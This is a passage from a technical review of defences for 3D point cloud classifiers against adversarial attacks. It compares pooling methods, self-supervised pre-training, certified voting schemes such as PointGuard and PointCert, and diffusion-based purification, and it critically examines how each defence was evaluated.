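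Suppose five points have the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 for one feature. Max pooling keeps 0.9, and during training only the point with that value receives a gradient for this feature. In a cloud of 1,024 points, 1,023 receive no gradient for each feature. The gradient can also jump to a different point, as it does if the attack raises the second value from 0.8 to 0.95. Sun and colleagues argue that this loss of information and lack of smoothness undermine the outer problem, in which the model learns from the attacked clouds.

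Median pooling was the worst choice, with 84.6% clean and 7.5% robust accuracy, even though statisticians value the median for its resistance to outliers. The median makes the inner problem harder to solve. In the example the median is 0.4, and an attacker who lifts that value past 0.8 gains nothing further, because 0.8 then becomes the median. Real clouds have many values close together, so each attack step probably changes the result very little. Sun and colleagues found that PGD needed many more steps to raise the loss with median pooling than with max or sum pooling. Training with seven steps therefore produces weak examples, which leave the model unprepared for the 200 steps of the test.

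Sum pooling gives every point the same gradient, which makes learning smoother, and robust accuracy rose to 25.1%. But it also gives every point the same weight, so a distinctive corner counts for no more than a point on a flat panel, and small shifts of many points add up. PointNet's clean accuracy dropped to 76.3%, and DeepSets fell from 71.1% with max pooling to 54.1%.

### Sorting-based pooling and DeepSym

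A network can also learn how to pool. Attention-based pooling computes a weight for each point and takes a weighted sum. The simpler versions use the same weight for all of a point's features, so they can't give a point a high weight for one feature and a low weight for another. In tests, three kinds of attention gave PointNet between 22.1% and 25.4% robust accuracy, no real improvement on a plain sum.

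Sorting avoids this restriction. For each feature separately, the network arranges the values of all the points in descending order and attaches learned weights to the ranks:

g_j = Σ W_ij · F̃_ij

where F̃_ij is the i-th largest value of feature j and W_ij is its weight. The order of the points in the file still makes no difference, because sorting erases it. Max pooling is the special case in which the first rank has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, and sum pooling is the case in which every rank has a weight of 1. With weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the five values above give 0.69. An attacker who raises the largest value by 0.3 shifts this result by 0.15, compared with 0.3 under max pooling. Every rank also passes some gradient back.

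FSPool, an existing method, works this way. SoftPool, another, keeps only the points that rank highest for each feature and combines them with a convolution. Sun and colleagues saw two weaknesses in these designs. Both sort immediately after an operation that sets about half of the values to zero, which makes the ordering unstable, and both are hard to deepen without adding many parameters. Their own version, DeepSym, passes the features through one more linear layer before sorting. It then feeds each sorted list through a small five-layer network shared by all features, so adding features hardly increases its size.

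The table gives percentage accuracies on ModelNet40 after PGD-7 training. PMA is the attention method that did best on PointNet.

| Pooling | PointNet, clean | PointNet, PGD-200 | DeepSets, PGD-200 | DSS, PGD-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 80.5 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 21.5 |
| Median | 84.6 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| Sum | 76.3 | 25.1 | 24.8 | 25.3 |
| PMA | 73.9 | 25.4 | 20.9 | 23.9 |
| FSPool | 82.8 | 29.8 | 25.3 | 26.1 |
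| SoftPool | 79.8 | 30.1 | 24.9 | 26.5 |
| DeepSym | 82.7 | 33.6 | 26.9 | 31.4 |

DeepSym roughly doubled PointNet's robust accuracy, from 16.1% to 33.6%, and slightly raised its clean accuracy. On DeepSets, DeepSym was only 2.1 points more robust than sum pooling, but its clean accuracy was 20 points higher, at 74.2%. The extra layers increase PointNet's time per object from 2.21 to 3.10 milliseconds and about double its memory use.

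Sun and colleagues then trained PointNet with PGD-20. Under PGD-200, DeepSym reached 47.0%, their paper's main result, while SoftPool reached 40.5% and max pooling 18.5%. Nearly tripling the number of attack steps in training added 13.4 points with DeepSym but only 2.4 with max pooling. This fits the explanation that max pooling keeps the model from learning much from strong adversarial examples.

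A separate experiment used PGD-7 again, but without the random rotations that PointNet's code applies to its training data. Robust accuracy improved because the task was easier, and DeepSym still led the other pooling methods by 13.6 points.

DeepSym's advantage was smaller on real scans. On ScanObjectNN, PointNet trained with single-step PGD reached a robust accuracy of 16.8% with max pooling and 22.8% with DeepSym. Sun and colleagues consider these results less representative because people can't recognise some of the clean scans either. That is a fair criticism of the dataset, but robots and cars also have to work with incomplete scans.

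### Checking for gradient obfuscation

An adversarially trained model could score well because of misleading gradients, as DUP-Net did. Sun and colleagues checked for this by attacking PointNet with three query-based attacks. Two of them, SPSA and NES, estimate a gradient by perturbing the input at random and measuring how the model's output changes. The third keeps a population of perturbations and, over many generations, selects the most damaging ones and varies them.

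None of these attacks uses the model's own gradients. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy with DeepSym was between 72.1% and 73.1% under the query attacks, but 52.5% and 55.4% under two iterative white-box attacks. The gradients evidently help the attacker. If the defence merely hid adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks, a query attack could still find them and would reduce accuracy more than a white-box attack does.

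This is good evidence but not proof, since the query attacks may have been too weak. Each had a budget of 2,000 queries or generations per object. SPSA and NES used 32 samples for every gradient estimate, so if each sample counts as a query, they could make only about 62 estimates for a cloud with 3,072 coordinates. As a second check, Sun and colleagues lengthened the PGD attack. Accuracy stopped falling after about 200 steps for most pooling methods, but was still falling after 1,000 with median pooling.

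The results for median pooling also show that testing with a weak attack can give a very misleading picture of robustness. Median pooling had the highest accuracy of the nine pooling methods under a single-step white-box attack, at 77.6% compared with 61.4% for DeepSym, but the lowest under PGD-200.

### Adding self-supervised tasks

Pooling is only one part of the architecture. In 2020, Sun and colleagues had left out networks such as DGCNN because these select nearest neighbours, a step without a usable gradient, which they expected to make adversarial training ineffective. A year later, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions*, found that DGCNN was the most robust architecture they tested. With ordinary adversarial training and the same nominal test, PGD-200 at 0.05, it reached 62.0%. PointNet with max pooling reached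 37.9%, and PCT, a transformer in which every point can influence every other, reached 49.1%. (The PointNet figure is more than twice the 16.1% of the earlier study, probably in part because of a better learning-rate schedule and different data augmentation.)

Their main question was whether self-supervised tasks, which need no human labels, could raise these figures. They tried three:

- In the rotation task, the model predicts how far an object has turned.
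- In the jigsaw task, they cut the space around an object into 27 or 64 small cubes and shuffle them, and the model predicts which cube each point came from.
- In the autoencoder task, the model compresses the cloud and rebuilds it.

They either pre-trained the network on a task and then trained it adversarially to classify objects, or trained it on both at once. Pre-training on the jigsaw gave the most reliable gains. The table shows robust accuracy in percent under PGD-200, with the best jigsaw setting in each case.

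| Model and dataset | Adversarial training | With jigsaw pre-training | Best ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, ModelNet40 | 37.9 | 52.1 | 53.5 |
| DGCNN, ModelNet40 | 62.0 | 67.4 | 69.4 |
| PCT, ModelNet40 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 57.9 |
| PointNet, ScanObjectNN | 23.7 | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| DGCNN, ScanObjectNN | 30.9 | 41.3 | 42.6 |
| PCT, ScanObjectNN | 20.5 | 27.4 | 28.9 |

The gains persisted across five random seeds, a useful check because picking the best of several settings can exaggerate a method's benefit. On ModelNet40, the best pre-trained models averaged 51.8% for PointNet (baseline 37.9%), 66.9% for DGCNN (baseline 61.7%) and 51.0% for PCT (baseline 48.9%). The improvement for PCT is small.

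Sun and colleagues attribute the pattern to the importance of local features. A disturbed point can affect PointNet's pooled features directly, whereas DGCNN's use of neighbouring points can dampen the disturbance. The jigsaw task forces a model to learn what small pieces of surface look like and where they belong. The explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not separate the effect of local features from the effects of other differences between the architectures.

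Training on both tasks at once was less reliable. It raised PointNet's robust accuracy to 46.7% at best, but with the jigsaw task it cut PCT's from 49.1% to as little as 40.9%. Sun and colleagues suspect that the tasks interfere. Rotating or shuffling a point cloud changes its coordinates, which are the model's only input, whereas doing the same to an image leaves the pixel values unchanged.

Pre-training can be ordinary or adversarial. By the count of passes above, ordinary pre-training for the same number of epochs adds about an eighth to the compute needed for PGD-7 training, whereas adversarial pre-training roughly doubles it. On ModelNet40, adversarial pre-training improved PointNet only a little (52.1% against 50.9%) and made DGCNN slightly worse. On the real scans, however, DGCNN reached 41.3% with it and 35.3% without.

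The ensembles in the last column combine the class scores of three models, each pre-trained on a different task. Attacks made for one model transferred poorly to the others, leaving accuracy at least about ten points higher than a direct attack did. Sun and colleagues ran PGD-200 on the combined system, so its score measures accuracy against an attacker who targets all three models together.

The pre-trained models also stayed ahead of ordinary adversarial training under AutoAttack, a stronger form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and under PGD with other bounds. At a bound of 0.06, slightly above the one used in training, PointNet classified 43.2% of objects correctly with pre-training and 25.1% without. Ordinary adversarial training cut the success rate of a targeted C&W attack on PointNet, limited to 0.05, from 98.3% to 11.2%. But the same adversarially trained model misclassified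 62.1% of objects under PGD-200, so testing with targeted C&W alone would make it look far safer than it is.

All these attacks move existing points. To defend against attacks that delete or add points, Sun and colleagues trained new models on each attack. With 100 salient points missing, PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 rose from 66.6% to 88.6% after training on deletions. This does not show how well a model trained on shifted points would handle missing ones. Defences do tend to work better against the attack they were trained on. A defence network that Jung and colleagues trained on one attack at a time averaged 86.2% on that attack and 74.8% on the others, so they trained on several kinds together.

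Recent results are hard to compare with these. For example, *Beyond Defenses* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2026) reports an average gain of 20.02 percentage points over undefended models on ModelNet40 without adversarial training. An average gain over several attacks can't be converted into an accuracy under PGD-200, so it doesn't show whether the method would beat an adversarially trained DGCNN at 62.0% or 67.4%.

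### Contrastive pre-training: PointACL

In contrastive learning, a network receives two altered versions of the same object, such as a rotated one and a cropped one, and learns to give them similar features that differ from those of other objects. This needs no labels, but the features are vulnerable to attack. *PointACL* (Huang, An and colleagues, 2022) pre-trained PointNet with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, then froze the network and trained only a final linear layer on ModelNet40. Robust accuracy was 4.03%.

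PointACL adds attacked clouds to the pre-training. Without labels there is no classification loss to raise, so the attack searches for the small shift that changes the network's features most. PointACL then uses the attacked cloud as another version of the same object and also penalises the distance between the clean and attacked features. A further version contains only points near edges and other places where the surface changes direction quickly.

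Robust accuracy rose to 27.51%, and most of the gain came from the extra penalty. Clean accuracy fell from 86.33% to 80.71%. In the same comparison, ordinary adversarial training with labels reached 44.49% robust and 82.54% clean accuracy. PointACL is therefore mainly of interest where labels are scarce or where many tasks share one pre-trained network.

The test was also much milder than PGD-200 at 0.05, with seven steps and a bound of 0.01. In the 2021 study by Sun and colleagues, PointNet with ordinary adversarial training kept an accuracy of 63.2% even at a bound of 0.02, which suggests that the baseline for PointACL was not strong.

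### Training on adversarial rotations: ART-Point

The min-max objective also works with changes other than small shifts. *ART-Point* (Wang, Yang and Tao, 2022) replaces the perturbed cloud x + δ with a rotated cloud Rx, where R can be any rotation about the origin. Rotation does not change an object's shape, but classifiers trained on upright objects often fail on rotated ones.

Their attack searches over three angles. For a turn φ about the vertical axis, the gradient follows from the gradients on the coordinates:

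∂L/∂φ = Σ ( −yᵢ · ∂L/∂xᵢ + xᵢ · ∂L/∂yᵢ )

At each step, the attack computes this quantity for all three axes and rotates the object around the axis with the largest effect on the loss. The attack succeeded 99.54% of the time on ordinary PointNet.

Training directly on the attacked objects led to overfitting, but Wang and colleagues noticed that a rotation that fools the model on one bench usually fools it on other benches. They therefore stored the harmful angles by class and drew from this pool at random during training. To save time, they built the pool once, by attacking PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, and then trained the final model in a single run. This takes far less computation than attacking the model again for every batch, but the pool is no longer updated as the model's weaknesses change.

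PointNet trained with random rotations had 55.6% accuracy under the rotation attack, 74.4% on randomly rotated objects and 76.7% on upright ones. ART-Point raised these to 85.6%, 84.3% and 85.5%. DGCNN did best, with 91.5%, 90.5% and 91.3%.

Both models scored higher under the attack than on random rotations, which is odd because a search for the worst rotation should do at least as much harm as a random one. Wang and colleagues also report that the attack succeeded 12.78% of the time against the retrained PointNet. If that is a share of the objects the model had classified correctly, accuracy under attack should be about 75%. The reported 85.6% may therefore come from rotations computed against another model, which would make the test static. The improvement on random rotations doesn't depend on the attack and is easier to trust. Neither result measures robustness to shifted points, since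 ART-Point trains only on rotations.

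## Voting over random subsets of points: PointGuard and certified robustness

Every score so far was measured against a particular attack, and a stronger attack could lower it, as happened to DUP-Net. A certified defence computes a number r for each point cloud and proves that changing r points or fewer cannot alter the prediction, whatever method the attacker uses and however far the points move. The proof shows only that the prediction will not change, so a certified prediction can still be wrong.

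Liu, Jia and Gong (2021), in *PointGuard*, published what they describe as the first such defence for point clouds that covers modified, added and deleted points. It works with any classifier and runs as follows:

1. Draw k points at random from the cloud, without repeats. The default is k = 16.
2. Classify this small subset with an ordinary network such as PointNet.
3. Repeat both steps 10,000 times and count the votes for each class.
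4. Predict the class with the most votes.

PointGuard uses small subsets so that most of them miss the altered points. Simple random sampling, the filter that deletes 500 of 1,024 points, keeps so many that fewer than one draw in 1,000 would miss ten altered points. A network trained on full clouds, however, is poor at recognising a chair from 16 points, so Liu and colleagues also trained the classifier on random subsets, which improved the results substantially.

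### From votes to a guarantee

If an attacker modifies r of the n points, the share of subsets that contain none of them is

q = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from n. These subsets are the same as before the attack, so their votes can't change. The attacker can influence only the remaining share, 1 − q. In the worst case, all of those subsets used to vote for the winning class and now vote for the runner-up. The winner loses 1 − q and the runner-up gains 1 − q, so the prediction is safe if

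p₁ − p₂ > 2 · (1 − q)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two classes' shares of the vote before the attack. The certified size is the largest r that satisfies this condition.

Suppose a cloud has 1,024 points, ten of them altered, and each subset contains 16 points. Then q is 85.4%, so the attacker can influence 14.6% of the subsets and shrink the lead by at most 29.3 percentage points. If "chair" has 70% of the votes and "stool" has 20%, the lead is 50 percentage points and the attack must fail. This lead would also survive 18 altered points, but not necessarily 19. If the vote shares are 55% and 30% instead, the lead is only 25 percentage points, and the theorem gives no guarantee against ten altered points.

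Deleting points does less harm in this calculation because it removes subsets without adding new ones. The theorem requires a lead of more than 14.6 percentage points for ten deleted points, compared with about 17 for ten added points.

Liu and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight. For any larger r, there is a classifier with the same vote shares that an attacker could fool or bring to a tie. The classifier in use may well be more robust than the bound guarantees, but showing this would require information about its inner workings. Even a unanimous vote certifies at most 43 modified points out of 1,024 when k is 16.

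A cloud of 1,024 points has about 6 × 10³⁴ subsets of 16, too many to count all their votes. PointGuard therefore estimates the vote shares from its 10,000 draws, using a lower bound for the winner and an upper bound for the runner-up. In the chair example, these bounds are roughly 68% and 22%, which reduces the certified size from 18 points to 16. The guarantee is probabilistic because the bounds can be wrong. Liu and colleagues set the chance of this to at most 1 in 10,000 for each cloud.

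### What PointGuard certifies on ModelNet40

Certified accuracy at r is the share of test clouds that the model classifies correctly with a certified size of at least r. It is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack that changes at most r points, whereas accuracy under one particular attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. The table gives results in percent for PointNet on clouds of 2,048 points.

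| Change to each cloud | PointGuard, certified | Comparison, under one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points modified | 69.7 | 0 (no defence) |
| 50 points deleted | 73.4 | 76.1 (DUP-Net) |
| 100 points deleted | 64.3 | 67.7 (DUP-Net) |
| 150 points deleted | 53.5 | 57.7 (DUP-Net) |

The first row is the most impressive, because the attacker may put the 30 points anywhere. In the other rows, PointGuard's certified accuracy, which is a guaranteed minimum, is only a few percentage points below the accuracy DUP-Net reached against one deletion attack. Liu and colleagues note that an undefended classifier can also score higher than PointGuard's certified accuracy when points are missing, which they take as a sign that existing deletion attacks are weak.

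*PointGuard* describes the loss of accuracy on clean clouds as slight, but the supplement to *CausalPC* (2024), a rival defence, puts it at nearly 10%. Smaller subsets increase this loss but slow the decline in certified accuracy as r grows.

Another drawback is the computation needed for 10,000 passes, although each pass handles only 16 points. Together they process 160,000 points, about 78 times as many as an adversarially trained model processes in its single pass over the full cloud.

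### PointCert: each point gets one vote

In PointGuard, one altered point can appear in many subsets. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by dividing the cloud into parts that do not overlap. It turns each point's coordinates into a string and applies the hash function MD5, which returns a large and seemingly random number. The remainder after dividing that number by 400 determines which of 400 parts the point belongs to. The classifier then labels each non-empty part, and each label counts as one vote.

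Adding or deleting a point can change only one vote, but modifying a point can change two, because its new coordinates may place it in a different part. If 300 parts vote for "chair", 60 for "stool" and ties go to "chair", the lead is 240 votes. Each changed vote can shrink the lead by two, so the prediction withstands 120 added or deleted points, or 60 modified ones. The procedure is deterministic, so the guarantee holds with certainty.

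On ModelNet40 clouds of 10,000 points, PointCert had a certified accuracy of 79% with 50 points changed in any way, and PointGuard had 0%. PointGuard got zero largely because Zhang and colleagues gave it subsets of 256 points, so that both methods would have similar accuracy without an attack. With subsets that large, the formula above certifies at most 26 modified points, even if the vote is unanimous. With subsets of 16, a lead of only about 15 percentage points in the vote would certify 50, but accuracy on clean clouds would be much lower. PointCert still seems to offer the better trade-off, and it takes less than 0.51 seconds per object. Its 79% isn't comparable with PointGuard's original 69.7%, because the first is for changes to 0.5% of the cloud (50 of 10,000 points) and the second is for changes to 1.5% (30 of 2,048).

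Zhang and colleagues also adapted existing attacks to the voting systems, choosing points that do the most damage across many subsets or parts. PointCert was usually more accurate under these attacks. PointGuard did better when the attack deleted thousands of points, because its subsets still contained 256 points each while PointCert's parts became nearly empty.

### Small shifts of every point

The guarantees of PointGuard and PointCert depend on how many points are altered, not on how far they move. PGD shifts nearly every point slightly, so r is close to 1,024 and no subset of 16 is free of altered points. This makes q zero, and PointGuard would then need a lead of more than 200 percentage points, when the maximum possible is 100. PointCert also fails to give a guarantee, because even a tiny shift changes a point's hash and can move the point to another part. The vote might still give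 the correct label, but neither method guarantees it.

Randomised smoothing, a method from image classification, is designed for small shifts. It adds random Gaussian noise to every coordinate, classifies many noisy copies and takes the majority. The proof needs only the vote shares, so, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, it works with any classifier. The guarantee covers every perturbation whose total Euclidean length is below a radius, which *Position* (2025) gives as

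radius = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. If all 1,024 points move the same distance, each can move about 0.02. PGD with a bound of 0.05 per coordinate can produce a perturbation of total length 2.77, more than four times the radius.

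Liu and colleagues compared PointGuard with smoothing and reported a certified accuracy of 0% for smoothing with 30 modified points. This result was almost inevitable, because they let each modified point move anywhere in the space, a distance of up to 3.46, and used σ = 0.5 for smoothing. To certify even one such point, the classifier would have to predict a different class for no more than about two in a trillion noisy copies, which no practical number of samples can establish. The two methods protect against different attackers, and the comparison used the kind that PointGuard is designed for.

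A more recent method, FreqCert, directly targets small shifts. In *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025) link each point to its nearest neighbours and compute patterns on the resulting graph, ranging from ones that vary slowly across the object to finely detailed ones. They group points by the pattern in which each responds most strongly, draw 32 overlapping subsets of 128 points, and take a vote over the classifier's predictions for the subsets. They report certified accuracy above zero up to a radius of about 0.12, while smoothing certified nothing beyond 0.02.

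These figures need caution because the published proof has gaps. It is meant to show that a small perturbation leaves most subsets with the same members, but those members may have moved, and the proof doesn't limit how the classifier responds to their new positions. It also treats the graph's patterns as fixed, although moving the points changes the graph. Another step wrongly assumes that 2x + x² is less than x/2 for small positive x. Even if the proof were repaired, a radius of 0.12 would allow all 1,024 points to move by less than 0.004 each.

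The smoothing baseline looks weak too. The proof for smoothing requires only that the number of points stay the same. It makes no assumptions about the relations between neighbouring points, so noise that disturbs them does not invalidate the guarantee, contrary to what Zhou and colleagues argue. Liu and colleagues had also used σ = 0.5, and their smoothed classifier was about as accurate as PointGuard on clean clouds, so the classifier in the later test may not have learned to handle noisy objects.

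3DCertify and 3DeformRS guarantee a prediction only against transformations such as rotating the whole object. All the points may move a long way, but they have to move together. Zhang and colleagues point out that neither method applies when an attacker can change individual points freely.

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, but researchers have tested it on the shifts that PointGuard's guarantee leaves out. An adversarially trained DGCNN kept 62.0% accuracy under PGD-200, and there is no comparable figure for PointGuard or PointCert. That protection may not carry over to other attacks, however. In *3D-ANC* (2025), an adversarially trained DGCNN kept only 5.5% accuracy under the KNN attack, less than the undefended model's 12.5%. PointGuard's guarantee holds for any attack that changes at most r points. A user who expects a few badly displaced or spurious points therefore has good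 reason to choose voting, while there is more evidence for adversarial training against small shifts across the whole cloud.

### CausalPC: averaging without a certificate

Averaging can also help without a proof, and it then needs far fewer passes. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CausalPC*, start from the idea that people recognise an object by its overall structure and ignore noise. Their system first removes outliers with SOR and then makes two kinds of altered copy. Ten copies contain 512 widely spaced points each, as a rough outline of the object. The other ten come from PU-Net, DUP-Net's upsampler, followed by random sampling back to 2,048 points. The classifier receives every pairing of an outline with a rebuilt cloud, and the system averages the 100 predictions:

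P(class) ≈ (1/100) · Σᵢ Σⱼ P(class | outlineᵢ, cloudⱼ)

Only the layers that combine the two inputs and the final linear layers need further training, for ten epochs on clean data. Accuracy on clean ModelNet40 objects changed little, rising from 86.2% to 86.9% for PointNet and falling from 88.9% to 87.3% for DGCNN. On ShapeNet, another collection of CAD models, PointNet's accuracy fell by 5.2 percentage points.

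CausalPC raised DGCNN's accuracy on attacked ModelNet40 objects from 29.2% to 72.0%, and the best competing defence reached 42.4%. The ShapeNet results, averaged over four untargeted attacks, allow a comparison with adversarial training:

| Model | No defence | SOR | Adversarial training | CausalPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 31.3 | 48.2 | 32.0 | 60.5 |
| DGCNN | 27.5 | 44.3 | 29.7 | 59.9 |
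| PointCNN | 56.0 | 61.3 | 26.3 | 60.8 |

Huang and colleagues trained the adversarial baseline on one attack, IFGM. Even against that attack, it scored only 23.7% with PointNet, so it was probably a weak example of adversarial training. On PointCNN, plain outlier removal did slightly better than CausalPC.

The larger doubt is how well CausalPC would withstand adaptive attacks. Huang and colleagues argue that the random sampling hides the true gradient and that only drastic changes would survive it. They concede that an attacker could send gradients back through the whole system, but they did not run this attack because, at 100 classifications per prediction, it required too much computation for them. The same argument about gradients failed for DUP-Net, which shares two of CausalPC's components. An attacker could also use fewer than 100 pairings at each step and average the gradients over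 several random draws. Until someone tries this, CausalPC's scores measure how it handles attackers who ignore the defence, whereas PointGuard's certified accuracy holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

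## Purification with diffusion models: PointDP and Ada3Diff

DUP-Net and IF-Defense rely on particular properties of clean clouds, such as few outliers or points spread evenly over a surface. A cloud can have these properties and still fool the classifier. Diffusion models learn more broadly what natural objects look like. To purify an input, the defence adds random noise, which masks the attacker's changes, and a neural network then removes the noise in small steps.

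### Adding noise and removing it

Training starts with clean clouds. Each noising step shrinks the coordinates slightly and adds Gaussian noise of variance β. One formula gives the result after t steps:

xₜ = √āₜ · x₀ + √(1 − āₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the original cloud, ε is standard normal noise drawn separately for every coordinate, and āₜ is the product of (1 − β) over the first t steps. As t increases, āₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0, so noise gradually replaces the shape. The network learns to predict ε from xₜ and t. To go back one step, the model subtracts part of the predicted noise and rescales the cloud. Repeating this step from pure noise generates a new object. Purification instead adds noise to the attacked cloud for a limited number of steps, t*, and then denoises it.

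Suppose ā is 0.99 at step t*, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and an attacker has moved a coordinate from 0.30 to 0.35. After noising, the coordinate varies around 0.299 if the input was clean and around 0.348 if it was attacked. A guess based on this one value about whether the input was attacked would be right only about 60% of the time. The denoiser has learned only natural shapes, so it will tend to move the point back to where it would lie on such a shape.

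If ā is 0.5 instead, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71, and the shrunken object extends only from −0.71 to 0.71. The noise hides the legs of a chair, and the denoiser may return a convincing object of another class. Increasing t* therefore removes more of the attack but also destroys more of the object.

The noise hides each coordinate's shift better than it hides the overall pattern of shifts. If PGD moves every coordinate of 1,024 points by 0.05, the total shift has a Euclidean length of 2.77, about 28 times the noise in any one direction, so someone who knew the pattern could still detect it easily. Purification succeeds only if the denoiser does not reconstruct what remains of the pattern as part of the shape.

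### PointDP

Sun and colleagues built PointDP on an existing diffusion model for point clouds. Because points carry no colour or texture, an encoder gives the denoiser extra guidance by compressing the input into a code z. PointDP adds noise to the input for 10 of the model's 200 steps, then denoises it using z. It needs no adversarial examples for training. But the encoder takes the attacked cloud as input before any noise is added, so the attack can also influence the result through z.

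The PointDP paper tests its defence on ModelNet40 with six classifiers, including PointMLP, a network of simple residual layers. Attacks could shift each coordinate by up to 0.05, move the whole point cloud by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.25, or delete 200 points. Without a defence, most of the shifting attacks cut accuracy to 0%.

In static tests, accuracy with PointDP was 69.1% to 83.5% when the attacker shifted points, 82.1% to 86.3% when the attacker added them, and 68.9% to 77.4% when the attacker deleted them. Clean accuracy fell by about five percentage points. The published version, *A Critical Revisit of Adversarial Robustness in 3D Point Cloud Recognition* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023), reports an advantage of 12.6% to 40.3% over earlier methods. The lower figure is the average gain over IF-Defense in the preprint.

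### Attacking the full pipeline

Sun and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks. One targets the encoder by making the code z as different as possible from the code of the clean cloud:

xₛ₊₁ = Π( xₛ + α · normalise(∇D(e(xₛ), z_clean)) )

where e is the encoder and D measures the difference between two codes. The update is otherwise the same as in PGD.

The other attack, which Sun and colleagues call BPDA-PGD, raises the classification loss of the whole system. Denoising is differentiable, and gradients did pass through it, although the attack's name suggests a rough substitute for a step that has no gradient. Sun and colleagues wrote the denoising as a stochastic differential equation and solved a companion equation in the opposite direction, which carries the gradient from the purified cloud back to the noisy one. The published formula omits the attacker's other route, through the encoder.

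The table gives accuracies in percent, with perturbations limited to 0.05 per coordinate. NAttack is a black-box attack that uses queries to learn which perturbations are likely to succeed.

| Classifier | Clean, no defence | Clean, PointDP | Static PGD | Adaptive BPDA-PGD | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 90.1 | 86.8 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 75.2 |
| PointNet++ | 92.8 | 87.9 | 80.6 | 78.6 | 77.9 |
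| DGCNN | 92.5 | 86.9 | 80.3 | 79.2 | 74.4 |
| PCT | 92.8 | 87.0 | 77.2 | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| CurveNet | 93.2 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 73.9 | 76.1 |
| PointMLP | 93.5 | 88.2 | 79.8 | 77.7 | 78.9 |

PointDP's accuracy was on average only 1.4 percentage points lower against the adaptive attack than against the static one, and 1.2 points lower under the Euclidean limit. By contrast, an adaptive C&W attack had cut DUP-Net's accuracy to zero. However, the adaptive runs took so much computation that Sun and colleagues used only 128 objects, which leaves each figure uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

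The adaptive attack, BPDA-PGD, also looks weaker than it should be. A good attack on the full system should do at least as much damage as one that ignores the purifier, but PointNet's accuracy was 69.7% under static AdvPC and 77.1% under BPDA-PGD. NAttack, which uses no gradients from the model, also did more damage than BPDA-PGD on three of the six classifiers. Both results suggest that BPDA-PGD's gradients did not guide the attack well.

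Sun and colleagues concede that PointDP still relies on gradient obfuscation. They argue that this is acceptable if the obfuscation is sophisticated enough, because every denoising step adds fresh randomness that an attacker can hardly model. Attackers usually deal with randomness by averaging the gradient over several random draws. When Sun and colleagues did this with AutoAttack, accuracy stayed between 75.9% and 79.9%. This result supports their argument, but doesn't show that a better-designed attack would fail. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, point out that researchers often test purification defences with attacks tailored to adversarial training, which may not be the most effective attacks against purification.

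### Adversarial training under black-box attacks

The same paper reports a serious problem for adversarial training. Sun and colleagues attacked three adversarially trained models with two gradient-based attacks, PGD and AutoAttack, and two gradient-free ones, SPSA and NAttack. The bound was again 0.05.

| Model | PGD | AutoAttack | SPSA | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 52.1 | 40.5 | 56.7 | 55.1 |
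| DGCNN | 67.4 | 56.4 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| PCT | 51.3 | 47.2 | 11.4 | 6.5 |

The PGD scores for PointNet and DGCNN match those of the best jigsaw-pre-trained models in the 2021 study, where DGCNN seemed the most robust architecture. Almost all of that robustness disappears under NAttack.

Sun and colleagues blame the nearest-neighbour layers in DGCNN and PCT, which select the k closest points and pass on their features. The gradient shows how a selected neighbour's features affect the loss, but not how moving a point would change the selection. PGD therefore misses many harmful changes, both when generating training examples and when testing the finished model. PointNet has no such layers, and the gradient-based attacks did more damage to it than the black-box ones, as one would expect if its gradients are informative.

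DGCNN's 62.0% under PGD-200 with ordinary adversarial training is therefore not a reliable estimate of its robustness either. With PointDP, DGCNN kept 74.4% under NAttack and 74.9% under SPSA, but some of that advantage may come from the purifier's randomness, which makes the answers to an attacker's queries noisy. The PointNet comparison is more reliable because the gap is larger. PointNet's lowest score at this bound was 40.5% with adversarial training and 69.7% with PointDP, so PointDP's true robustness would have to be far below its measured robustness for the order to reverse.

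### Ada3Diff: choosing the noise level for each input

PointDP adds the same amount of noise to every cloud. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Ada3Diff*, argue that a barely altered object needs little noise and a badly distorted one needs more. They estimate the distortion from how far points lie from the local surface. For each point xᵢ, they take its ten nearest neighbours, fit the plane that best matches this small group, and measure the point's distance from it. The score for the whole cloud is the average:

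E = (1/N) · Σ |(xᵢ − pᵢ) · nᵢ|

where pᵢ is the centre of the group and nᵢ is a unit vector perpendicular to the plane. On a flat tabletop the score is close to zero, and it rises if an attack scatters points above and below the surface.

Zhang and colleagues turned the score into a noise level by computing it for all the clean clouds and dividing the range into quarters. A new cloud gets 5, 10, 15 or 20 noising steps, depending on which quarter its score falls in. Ada3Diff then denoises the cloud, and it runs the whole procedure four times. Its diffusion model has no encoder, so an attacker can't target one as they can in PointDP.

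The estimate can be misleading, though. If the quarters hold equal numbers of clean objects, one clean object in four gets the maximum noise, and these are likely to be intricate ones such as plants. An attack that slides points along the surface, such as SI, hardly raises the score, so the attacked object gets little noise.

Zhang and colleagues tested Ada3Diff mainly with CurveNet on ModelNet40. Most of the attacks could shift a coordinate by up to 0.18, more than three times PointDP's bound. AOF attacks the slowly varying part of a shape and is designed to transfer between models. The last column gives accuracy under a PGD attack that takes the defence into account.

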